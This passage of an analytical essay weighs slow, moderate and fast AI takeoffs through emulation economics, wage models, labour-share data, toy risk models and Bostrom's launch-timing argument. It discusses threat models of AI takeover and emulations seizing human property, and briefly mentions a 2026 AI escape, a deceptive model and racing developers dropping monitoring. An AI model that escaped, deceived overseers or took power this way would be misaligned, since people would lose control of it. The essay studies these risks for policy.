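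Enhancements would best help people compete with AI if the human brain contributes something that AI can't supply more cheaply. Hanson imagined "cyborgs" wrapped in electronic aids who would remain productive because the aids couldn't do nearly as much without a human brain. But he was describing a world without human-level AI. In a world with it, he thought there might be hardly any point in working except for pleasure.

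Experiments with teams of people and AI suggest that the brain's contribution could shrink. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Teaming up tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Many of the experiments involved simple decisions and people with little practice working with AI, so well-designed teams might do better, but a person who often overrules a better system will still make its results worse.

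The biological part of a merged worker is also slow. In *The unbearable slowness of being* (2025), Zheng and Meister estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, even though their senses take in vastly more information. If they are right, most of the delay comes from the brain, so a faster connection to a computer would help much less than one might expect. When an AI can make a decision in one second but a person needs a minute to approve it, a merged worker who approves everything is about sixty times slower than an AI working alone. That creates strong pressure to let the AI make more decisions without approval.

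People could still set broad goals and leave the details to the AI, as a client tells an architect what a building is for. They would keep real influence as long as the AI pursued those goals faithfully. But that influence would depend on the AI's alignment rather than on any enhancement, since an aligned AI could take the same instructions by voice.

Becoming an emulation would remove the biological limit on how fast a person's mind can run, but it wouldn't make most people competitive. In the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that almost everyone would lack the skills to compete in a market for emulated workers, even if uploading were free. A fairly good engineer would be competing with a million copies of an outstanding one. Yudkowsky added that people couldn't simply install the improvements AI made to its own thinking. He expected that by the time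 technology could fit those improvements into a human mind, AI could build a much better mind from scratch for the same cost.

### Would being outcompeted mean being harmed?

Hanson thinks people without enhancements could be in a similar position to pensioners, who can't compete with workers in their thirties but may still live comfortably on savings that the law protects. In his 1994 article, he argued that emulations would reduce wages but increase total wealth. People who had spread their savings across shares, land and loans to emulations could stop working and keep getting richer. He suggested taxing emulations to support those who would otherwise lose out. He accepted that unenhanced people's descendants would own a declining fraction of the world's wealth, and called them "a rich but marginalized lineage".

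Shulman doubted that the emulations would go on respecting people's property. In his example, millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live on Google's computers and specialise in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another programmer, Bob, can do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for the computers they run on, so Google is about to evict them, which for an emulation means death.

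If the Alices refuse eviction, they have a strong reason to seize the wealth of the people who own the computers, and other emulations who expect to be evicted too have a reason to help. Shulman noted that most genocides of the past century involved killing a relatively prosperous minority and taking its property, and unenhanced people would be such a minority. If the Alices accept eviction, somebody must have found a way to make emulations extremely obedient, and a government could use the same methods to build a loyal army and take over the world.

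Hanson replied that people with ordinary personalities have accepted terrible poverty, slavery and inequality throughout history, usually without a revolt or a totalitarian state. He also suggested that owners could avoid rebellion by promising obsolete emulations a cheap retirement in a slow virtual world, replacing them gradually, or not keeping large numbers of doomed copies close together. He didn't know which would work but was confident that something would.

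His examples show that a society can survive great cruelty without a revolution. They are less reassuring about a society where the poor outnumber the rich by hundreds to one and also think faster. Copies of the same person might also coordinate unusually well. In *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition could favour groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group, and that these groups could pose a greater risk of overriding human values. Hanson doubted that copies would be so loyal, pointing out that twins fight.

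AI might not fear deletion as Alice does, so it might have less reason to revolt, but Shulman's problem otherwise applies to it too. AI systems that aren't reliably obedient may take people's property for their own purposes, and even if the systems are reliably obedient, people still have to worry about whoever gives the orders.

Hanson also argues that groups rarely rob each other when they live under the same institutions. He wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but then blond people might be next, and some of the short people's best friends are tall. Revolts and wars are more common between groups that live apart. He therefore wanted emulations to live and trade with everyone else, and warned against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. Following this advice would limit how much the tax could raise for people who own nothing. The advice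 is also hard to reconcile with his suggestion that owners could put hardware in emulations' bodies to track and disable them.

Trade would give stronger rivals a reason to keep the peace as long as people had something to offer. A lawyer may hire a typist even though the lawyer types faster, because the lawyer's time is worth more in court. But dealing with people also takes effort. In a dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote for the debate, humans don't trade ideas with chimpanzees because explaining an idea would take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution would be worth. Shulman added that the usual selfish reasons for treating a weaker group well, such as trading with it or taxing it, disappear once the group's labour is worth less than it costs to keep its members alive. People might still have land and other assets to trade, but a stronger group could take those.

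People without enhancements could lose the competition safely only if they owned enough assets, or had a secure enough right to an income, before their work lost its value. Courts and police would have to protect them against richer, more capable rivals. The strongest groups would also have to rely on the same property laws as everyone else, and believe that robbing people would put their own property at risk. That last condition is hard to meet, because societies have often protected most people's property while taking one group's. For example, colonial governments in North America enforced settlers' claims to land taken from Indigenous people.

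The protection would also have to last. An emulation that thought a hundred times as fast as a person would experience a thirty-year human retirement as 3,000 years, longer than any existing legal system has survived.

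## What happens to pay and living standards at different speeds?

Most people can't live off what they own, so their living standards during a takeoff would depend on wages or government payments. A slower takeoff is probably better for wages, which tend to rise when businesses build new machines at least as fast as they automate work. A faster takeoff would produce more wealth sooner, along with benefits such as new medicines, but workers might get little of the money unless governments redistributed it. American workers' share of national income is already at a record low, though most of the long decline seems to have causes other than AI.

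### Why cheap AI limits wages

If an AI system can do a bookkeeper's job equally well for $2 an hour, employers who are free to choose won't pay a person much more than that for long. A contract, a cautious boss or clients who prefer people might protect the bookkeeper's wage for a while, and the law might require a human for some jobs.

Some economists take comfort in comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin describe a common version of this argument. Even if AI comes to surpass people as much as people surpass ants, using it for one job means not using it for another, so it could still be worth leaving some work to people.

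Suppose an AI system costs $2 an hour to run and can write ten reports or answer twenty emails in that time. A person can write one report or answer ten emails. The person is slower at both, but the gap is smaller for emails, so they would earn more answering emails. The AI answers an email for 10 cents, so the person's ten emails are worth $1 an hour. The person could still find work at that wage, but nobody in a rich country could live on it. If the minimum wage were $10 an hour, nobody would offer the job.

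The person would earn much more if computing power were scarce. If other businesses would pay $40 for the same hour of computing, each email would cost $2 and the person could earn $20 an hour. The ceiling on the person's pay therefore depends on how fast the supply of computing power grows relative to demand.

### When automation raises pay and when it lowers it

Machines have been taking over human tasks for two centuries, yet wages in rich countries have risen greatly. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model when wages would stop rising. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. Adding up a spreadsheet is near the bottom, and walking over rough ground on two legs is near the top. As computers improve, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking, and only people can do the rest.

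The economy needs every kind of task, so a shortage of one holds back the others. When a restaurant chain automates its kitchens, for example, the cooks look for work as waiters, which pushes waiters' pay down. If the chain then builds many more automated kitchens, it needs more waiters, which pushes their pay up. Wages depend on whether automation displaces workers faster than this kind of expansion creates demand for them.

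With the settings Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, and as long as labour is scarcer than machines, the economy produces:

Y = A ÷ (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

Y is output, Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the stock of machines and other capital, L is the number of workers and A is general productivity. Their simulated economy starts with machines able to do 61% of tasks. Setting everything else to 100 at the start, the model gives:

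| | Capital | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do 61% of tasks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines can do 80%, with no new capital | 100 | 131 | 44 |
| Machines can do 80%, and capital has more than doubled | 217 | 225 | 132 |
| Machines can do everything | 217 | 257 | 36 |

A sudden jump in automation from 61% to 80% more than halves wages, even though the economy produces nearly a third more. If businesses have time to double their capital first, the same jump raises wages by about a third. Once machines can do everything, extra capital no longer raises wages, and people earn only what they would have earned with no machines.

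Wages can also collapse before machines can do everything. In another of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91% of them. A long rise in pay would therefore be little reassurance that wages will hold up in the next stage of automation.

If machines can never do some tasks, the effect on wages depends on the speed of automation. In the main simulations, pay grows by about 2% a year in the long run when businesses automate 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Faster automation is better for workers up to about 9% a year, because it makes the economy more productive. Beyond that, investment can't keep up with automation, so wages grow by only 6% a year when the automation rate is 15%, and they collapse when it is above 18%. These growth rates are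 far too high to be forecasts, but they show that workers can lose from automation that is either too slow or too fast.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Wages | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual, with 1% of remaining tasks automated each year | Rise almost as fast as output | Grows by about 2% a year |
| Machines can do everything in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 | Eventually grows by 18% a year |
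| Machines can do everything in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Takes off sooner |
| A burst of automation, after which some hard tasks remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 | Grows more slowly once wages recover |

In the last scenario, workers spend about six years on very low pay while businesses build enough machines to make human work scarce again. Many 60-year-olds could not wait that long for pay to recover, although a 30-year-old could.

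A government could protect wages by slowing automation. In the twenty-year scenario, it would leave automation alone until about year 14 and then slow it, and wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost everything it could have produced. This result assumes that no other country overtakes it.

The model may be too optimistic about slow automation. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and assign it a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour is no longer scarce after about 25 years.

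The model also has only one household, which owns all the capital, so it gets richer from profits even as its wages collapse. A real family with a mortgage and no shares would lose its income.

### Could total pay rise after human-level AI?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about workers' total earnings, though not about their share of income. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy needs more of it to keep growing, as it does with producing energy and advancing science. The rest is "supplementary" work, which might include live performance and hospitality.

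AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because a fixed number of people could never do enough of any kind of bottleneck work for an economy that kept expanding. People might keep some supplementary jobs permanently, but only because their pay stays below the cost of the computing power that would replace them.

Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, and workers' share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. On the higher estimate, 8 billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁷. If computers reached 10³⁰, a billion times today's capacity, human work would be worth less than 1% of output. Reaching that capacity would take thirty years if it doubled every year. Workers' share would fall that low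 sooner if AI could do the same work with less computing power than a brain uses.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before advanced AI, because they could move to a zone without it and produce what they used to. But his proof starts from an economy with no computing power and assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. Real workers would also need land, tractors and power stations, and would have to outbid AI companies for them.

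That assumption explains most of the apparent conflict with Korinek and Suh. In their model, workers start out with plenty of machines, which make human work more valuable, and wages later fall to what workers could earn without any. Restrepo's workers start without machines, so they can't lose pay this way. Korinek and Suh's starting point is more realistic for someone who earns a living today.

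In *We Won't be Missed*, the effect on workers also depends on what limits the speed of automation. If computing power is the limit, businesses automate a job only when they have enough computing power to spare. Total pay rises throughout, and workers move gradually out of each task. If computing power is plentiful and software is the limit, a breakthrough can wipe out a whole occupation's advantage at once. Accountants might lose much of their income in a month, while electricians, whose work AI still couldn't do, might earn far more than before.

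Physical work might be the last to be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) estimates that dexterous robots need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, at least a hundred times as much computing power as a language model needs for reasoning. If that much computing power remained too expensive, people would keep these jobs and a positive share of income for a long time. They would keep them forever only if computing power stopped growing or some tasks proved impossible to automate. Better software could also reduce the computing power needed, so the estimate is a reason to expect delay more than permanent protection.

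### What economists expect

Most economists expect much smaller changes than these models allow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It asked them what would happen to the American economy if AI progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030.

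In the slow scenario, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes it, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it completes five-day coding tasks and manages complex business roles. In the rapid one, it runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives the economists' forecasts for the share of adults who will have a job or be looking for one, which was 62.6% in 2025:

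| AI progress by 2030 | Probability, according to economists | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14% | 55.0% |

The economists thought AI would cause only about half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or roughly 10 million jobs. They expected the economy to grow 3.5% a year in that scenario, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. The extra growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. They expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

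Growth of 3.5% a year is surprisingly low for a world in which robots do almost everything in a factory. Christiano's "slow" takeoff involves growth of about 19% a year. The economists pointed out that power stations take years to build and that AI could raise productivity as slowly as electricity did. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 was wide, from 1% to 7%.

Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* praises the survey for separating disagreements about AI from disagreements about how the economy would respond. For that reason, the answers about the economy are still useful, even though the probabilities now look out of date. The survey closed months before Lifland and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts and METR published its findings on Anthropic.

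### Is AI already reducing workers' share of income?

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that wages and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929. According to Fortune (2026), the share was 58% in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025. It fell by an average of about 0.15 percentage points a year over those 45 years, then by 1.8 points in the next year, although revisions could change the latest figures.

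Workers can earn more from a smaller share of total income if that income grows fast enough. Their share fell from 51.4% to 49.6%, so total income had to grow by 3.6% to keep their combined pay steady. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that total income grew after inflation at an annual rate of 2.3% in the second quarter and 4.4% in the third, so total pay probably didn't change much. The economist Gregory Daco similarly told Fortune (2026) that pay in the second quarter was flat or slightly down after inflation.

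Daco also thinks the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay mostly came before the AI boom. GDN Online mentions weaker unions and globalisation as causes of the longer decline in workers' share of income. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, compares the fall since the pandemic with earlier ones. Workers' share usually drops as the economy recovers from a recession, and the latest drop looked much like those before 2000.

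The New York researchers found that the fall in workers' share happened within industries, and that growth in industries that employ few people contributed almost nothing. One of them told S&P Global (2026) that workers' share seemed to be falling across all industries. If AI were the main cause, we would expect a much larger fall in software and customer service than in construction. But their charts end in 2025, so this evidence can't explain the sharp drop since then.

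Who has gained is also disputed. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, notes that American wages and salaries rose by 68% between early 2015 and early 2026, while dividends and interest payments rose by only 52%. Homeowners' estimated rental income grew faster than wages, as did taxes on production and imports. Companies kept most of their extra profits to reinvest, and these retained profits rose by 168%. That weakens the claim that shareholders are receiving the money now, but they can still benefit from higher share prices because they own the companies that kept it. The rise in homeowners' estimated rental income doesn't help tenants.

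AI could be reducing workers' share of income without replacing many of them. Spending on data centres creates large profits for chip companies, which employ few people relative to their sales. If that explains the decline, workers' share could recover when the building boom ends, though it probably won't if AI starts to replace workers on a large scale.

### Who gains and loses at each speed?

In a takeoff lasting days or weeks, wages would hardly have time to change. Many people would get their next pay cheque as usual, and their living standards after that would depend on whoever controlled the AI.

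A takeoff lasting a few years could be very hard on workers. Suppose an accountant loses her job and spends two years training as a nurse. If wages collapse after three years, as in Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, she gets only one year of a nurse's pay. If the takeoff lasted twenty years, the same training could easily be worthwhile. Young people could also avoid occupations that AI was likely to take over, and many older workers could retire before AI could do their jobs.

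Even with enough time, retraining might not achieve much. It was the most popular policy among the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, with 72% in favour. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected retraining to bring 1% of adults, about 2.8 million people, back into the labour force by 2030, but they also expected participation to fall by 3.5 percentage points. They gave retraining support only a 10% chance of becoming policy.

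Redistribution could help people who can't find new work at any wage. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a basic income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land or oil, and sharing the income from it. In the survey, 37% of economists favoured a basic income and 38% opposed it, and they expected it to reduce the labour force by 2 percentage points. A smaller labour force is a serious drawback while employers still need workers, but it matters much less if AI can do their jobs.

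Fast growth would reduce the share of national output needed for redistribution. If replacing workers' lost pay took 30% of output at first, and output grew by 18% a year, the same payments would take less than 6% after ten years. With growth of 2%, they would still take about 25%. But a government can tax only income within its jurisdiction. If a Californian company's AI replaced call centre workers in the Philippines, the American government could tax the profits, while the Philippine government would have to support the unemployed.

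In a slower takeoff, governments would have more time to design these payments but face less pressure to introduce them. If AI pushed 2% of the remaining workers out of their jobs each year, a third would have lost their jobs after twenty years, but only about 8% in any four-year election cycle. Other voters might blame those workers for choosing the wrong career. If the same third lost their jobs in two years, almost every voter would know several of them. In spring 2020, the US government began sending $1,200 payments to most adults within weeks of the pandemic closing businesses. It hasn't responded nearly as strongly to the 45-year fall in workers' share of income.

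But governments can end emergency payments as quickly as they start them, and workers who lost their jobs within two years would have to rely on their votes and other people's generosity to keep the payments going. A slow takeoff offers a better chance of lasting protection if workers bargain for it while they can still strike.

Speed would also bring some benefits forward. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well as ordinary work, technology improves so fast that wages eventually rise again, and growth becomes explosive soon after year ten. They expect shortages of land or materials to limit this in practice. Restrepo predicts faster but steady growth:

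growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and computing power grows by 20% a year, output grows by 40%. Restrepo assumes computing power grows at a fixed rate, so growth doesn't explode. Korinek and Suh instead let a richer economy build more machines, which then do more research.

On either account, living standards could improve in ways that wages don't measure. If AI helped researchers discover a treatment for Alzheimer's disease that arrived in 2032 instead of 2047, it would help millions of people who would otherwise miss it, so delay means lost lives as well as lost money. But patients would still need a way to pay for the treatment. About half of Americans get their health insurance through an employer, so a worker who lost her job to AI might also lose the insurance she needed to get it.

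## Is a moderate takeoff the best case or the worst?

Faster progress could save people who would otherwise die waiting for new medicines, while slower progress would give people longer to protect their jobs and their say in how society runs. A moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, might offer some of both benefits. It might also last long enough for an arms race and mass unemployment but end before governments could deal with either. Which outcome is more likely depends mainly on how quickly extra time makes AI safer and how quickly people lose influence in the meantime, and nobody has measured either rate. Six months and six years both count as moderate, but six years looks considerably better. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts for 2027 point to the shorter end.

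### What Bostrom expected

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that a moderate takeoff would give people "some chance to respond but not much time to analyze the situation". He thought they wouldn't have time to try different approaches in turn, and would struggle with complicated problems that needed many parties to cooperate. He also expected them to have to rely on existing political systems, surveillance programmes and network security standards, because they wouldn't have time to develop new ones.

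In a slow takeoff, countries could negotiate treaties and universities could train new kinds of experts, and better ideas would replace most of the preparations people had made beforehand. In a fast takeoff, hardly anything except those preparations would matter. A moderate takeoff would therefore favour countries whose institutions already worked. For example, if a takeoff lasted two years, a regulator that already had the power to inspect AI companies could use it, while a country without such a regulator might spend most of that time setting one up.

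Bostrom also expected more secrecy in a moderate takeoff than in a slow one, when news would have plenty of time to get out. A company or a military programme might limit knowledge of the takeoff to a small group of insiders. But intelligence agencies might be watching the most promising projects, and a government that noticed in time could nationalise a project or shut it down.

Bostrom was less sure about the effects of political turmoil. People would compete to profit from the change, which could wreck a careful response or allow more radical solutions than people would accept in calmer times. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines digital workers flooding the labour market over several years. Laid-off workers protest, and the government responds with a guaranteed income or a special tax on employers who use digital workers. These measures last only if their supporters can build them into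 permanent power structures. Bostrom thought such rapid change might give small groups unusual influence, which could help officers planning a coup as well as campaigners for a guaranteed income.

A moderate takeoff is also the hardest case in which to predict whether one project will win outright. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop, including nuclear bombs, satellites and long-range missiles, and found that the nearest rival was between one and 60 months behind the leader. A fast takeoff would probably be over before such a rival had started, while in a slow one several projects would probably advance together. A moderate takeoff would last about as long as these gaps, so either outcome is plausible.

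Suppose takeoff lasts a year and one project starts six months before its rival. Each project needs nine months to reach the point where its AI does most of its own improving, then three more to reach superintelligence. The leader reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches even the nine-month point. The race could look fairly close for most of the year and still end with one project able to impose its will on everyone else.

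### Why a moderate pace might be best

A moderate takeoff would produce warnings while people could still switch the systems off. In 2026, OpenAI responded within weeks to a break-in, an escape and a deceptive model. A company could make dozens of such corrections in five years, but perhaps only a handful in six months.

Accidents might also push governments to act. *Superintelligence* describes an argument that a small or medium-sized disaster works like a vaccine, because it frightens people into preparing for a larger one. Bostrom calls this argument callous and doesn't endorse it. A frightened government might well choose a bad policy. But if an accident did change people's minds, many of those who dealt with it would still be in office when much stronger systems arrived a few years later.

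A moderate takeoff would also leave less time than a slow one for competition to wear away human influence. In Millidge's example, people's share of wealth falls by 2% a year, which leaves them with 36% after fifty years but about 90% after five. Most people who knew how to run a hospital or a ministry without AI would still be of working age after five years, so they could take over again if they had to.

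Bostrom saw a similar advantage in faster takeoffs generally. They are more likely to produce a single authority, which could stop rivals from fighting wars or competing until nothing people value is left. He thought it might be worth accepting more danger during takeoff to avoid those failures afterwards. This is an advantage only if people would want to live under that authority. A moderate takeoff is also less likely than a fast takeoff to produce a single authority.

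A slow takeoff could also change which countries end up with power. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that if advanced AI arrives later, society has longer to prepare, but authoritarian countries will probably control more of the future. That argument is about when AI arrives, not how long takeoff lasts, but a takeoff lasting decades might have the same effect because countries that are now behind would have time to catch up.

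### Why it might be worst

A takeoff of a year or two is long enough for a dangerous race but may be too short for a treaty to end it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes how developers might try to get ahead by spending less on safety research, refusing to wait for tests and dropping safeguards that slow their systems down. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring takes extra computing power, which a company only weeks ahead of its rival would be tempted to use for research. Stealing a model would also be more useful than in a fast takeoff, because the model would take months to go out of date.

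Workers could lose their jobs faster than they could retrain, as in Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid progress will force hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. In a two-year takeoff, a legislature might pass only one major law, and would probably write it for the systems that existed at the start.

People might also get used to each step. If a company released a slightly better model every two months for three years, perhaps none of the 18 releases would seem worth stopping. American opinion polls from 2026 give some reason to doubt that people would adjust this way.

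These objections can't all apply fully at once. The public won't stay calm if AI puts millions of people out of work within three years. It may stay calm if companies keep their best systems to themselves, but then mass unemployment will come later. The objections are also much stronger for a takeoff of six months than for one of six years. Someone could steal a model within six months, but a legislature would not have time to pass and enforce almost any law. In six years, it could pass a law, find its flaws and pass a better one.

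### A simple model with invented numbers

A small model shows how the best takeoff length depends on the two unmeasured rates. All its numbers are invented, so its results are not a forecast.

Suppose a takeoff lasting T years carries two risks. Haste may lead to a disaster, such as an AI takeover. That risk is 50% if takeoff is instant and falls by about 18% with each extra year. Competition may also wear away human influence until people can't get it back, with a chance of h each year. Then:

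total risk = 0.5 × e^(−T/5) + 1 − e^(−hT)

| Length of takeoff | Risk from haste | Total risk if h is 1% a year | Total risk if h is 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 41% | 42% | 46% |
| 5 years | 18% | 23% | 41% |
| 12 years | 5% | 16% | 50% |
| 30 years | 0.1% | 26% | 78% |

If h is 1%, the total is lowest at about 12 years. If h is 5%, it is lowest at about 4.6 years, and even then it is 40%. (Adding the risks counts some cases twice, because both disasters could happen. Correcting for this changes 12.1 years to 11.8 and hardly affects the other result.)

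When influence erodes quickly, changing the length of the takeoff helps fairly little. With h at 5%, the total stays between 40% and 50% for every length up to 12 years. Reducing h to 1% in a five-year takeoff would help far more, cutting the total from 41% to 23%.

The best length also depends on how quickly extra time reduces the risk from haste. In the table above, that risk halves about every three and a half years. With other rates, the best length would be:

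| Time for the risk from haste to halve | Best length if h is 1% | Best length if h is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 years | 2.4 years |
| 3.5 years | 12 years | 4.6 years |
| 14 years | 23 years | As short as possible |

One invented pair of rates favours a slow takeoff, another favours a fast one, and several favour a moderate one. Real evidence doesn't narrow this down much. Sahoo's estimate of how quickly people would lose influence comes from a simulation, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report suggest it would be very hard to tell how fast the risk from haste was falling.

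Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used similar reasoning to ask when humanity should launch superintelligence. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than that year's background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. People who cared mostly about their own survival would accept an even higher risk.

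The most doubtful assumption in the two-risk model is that people lose influence at a steady rate per year. They might instead lose it as AI becomes more capable, however long that takes. A slower takeoff would then spread the same loss over more time and would always be safer. Millidge's leak works partly this way, since it speeds up when the economy grows faster. But people also lose influence as years pass, because they retire, forget skills and get used to relying on AI. The real process is probably a mixture of the two, so the model is likely to exaggerate the danger of a slow takeoff.

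The model also stops counting when takeoff ends. People could go on losing influence afterwards unless whoever controlled superintelligence, or superintelligence itself, protected them.

### What delay costs people alive today

If a good outcome comes late, some people will also die before they can benefit from it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 62 million people die each year, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

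He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching would therefore raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

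The choice changes if people can wait while safety improves. Bostrom calculates the best delay as:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400) are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative answer, the best choice is to launch immediately.

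| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People should wait longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very fast, a short wait gives them most of the benefit. If it hardly improves at all, waiting mainly means that more of them die before the wait is over.

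Bostrom's paper is about when to launch superintelligence, but a longer takeoff would postpone many of the same benefits as a later launch. For people alive today, an average death rate of 2.5% a year works much like extra erosion in the two-risk model. Adding it to the erosion rate h shortens the best takeoff from 12 years to about 6.4 if h is 1%, and from 4.6 years to 2.3 if h is 5%. This probably overstates the harm of a longer takeoff, because weaker AI could save some lives along the way, though Bostrom doubts that it would quickly save many, since new treatments need long trials.

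His more detailed model comes close to recommending a moderate takeoff. He assumes that researchers will learn much more about safety once they have a human-level system to study. With his numbers, the risk nearly halves in the first 16 months after that system exists, then takes five more years to fall by a further 23%. The best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach human-level AI quickly and then be ready to slow down.

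The best launch date depends heavily on how people value extra years of life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers a case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year. If every year of life counts equally, it is best to launch at once. If people care 3% less about each later year, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again. If, in addition, extra years matter less to people who already have many, the best delay is 4.4 years.

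People would also disagree because they have different amounts to lose. An 85-year-old with heart disease may not survive a five-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly would. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch, so a policy that gave priority to the worst off would favour speed.

### Does his calculation leave out too much?

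Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive today. One commenter objected that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another replied that most people do care mainly about themselves and their living relatives. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they would accept a large risk of extinction.

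Olle Häggström makes a similar objection in *Full speed ahead!* and adds that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He also expects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, adding up years of life is a poor guide to what people want.

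In the same comments, Kulveit pointed out that people want things that a count of healthy years doesn't capture, such as the world's survival and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that AI could explain the world better and that most technology is already a mystery to most of its users. He also said the calculation covers only one part of a fuller moral view.

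His reply about understanding doesn't settle the question of control. A patient whose doctor explains everything clearly but won't let them refuse treatment understands the treatment but has no control over it. In Bostrom's calculation, 1,400 healthy years under an AI that nobody could overrule would count as a complete success. It therefore gives a reason to care about lost welfare, but it can't be used to work out how much welfare people should give up to stay in charge.

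### How the three speeds compare

A moderate takeoff isn't clearly the best or worst case for any of the four main dangers. Its results vary most with its exact length and with whether governments and companies have prepared before it starts.

| Danger | Slow (decades or centuries) | Moderate (months or years) | Fast (minutes to days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt takeover by AI | Lowest risk, if people use the time | High over a few months, lower over several years | Highest risk, because only earlier preparations help |
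| Slow displacement of people | Most years of competition, but also the most time to resist | Jobs may go quickly, but many people still have the skills to take over again | Little during takeoff, and afterwards it depends on who or what is in control |
| Concentrated power | Several projects probably keep up, though one country could outgrow the rest | Could go either way, and secrecy helps small groups | Very likely, because the first project probably has no rival |
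| Lost benefits | Over a billion people die in the first twenty years, some of whom faster progress might have saved | Months or years of avoidable deaths | Almost none, if takeoff goes well |

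## Can a slower takeoff be chosen, and would people keep control in one?

Governments could probably slow a takeoff if the United States and China agreed to police the chips that AI runs on. A single company can do much less, because the pace depends mostly on the technology and on the company's rivals. A slower pace also wouldn't guarantee that people stay in charge. One of the most detailed plans for a slowdown ends with people giving AI powers they can't take back.

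### Altman's case for starting early

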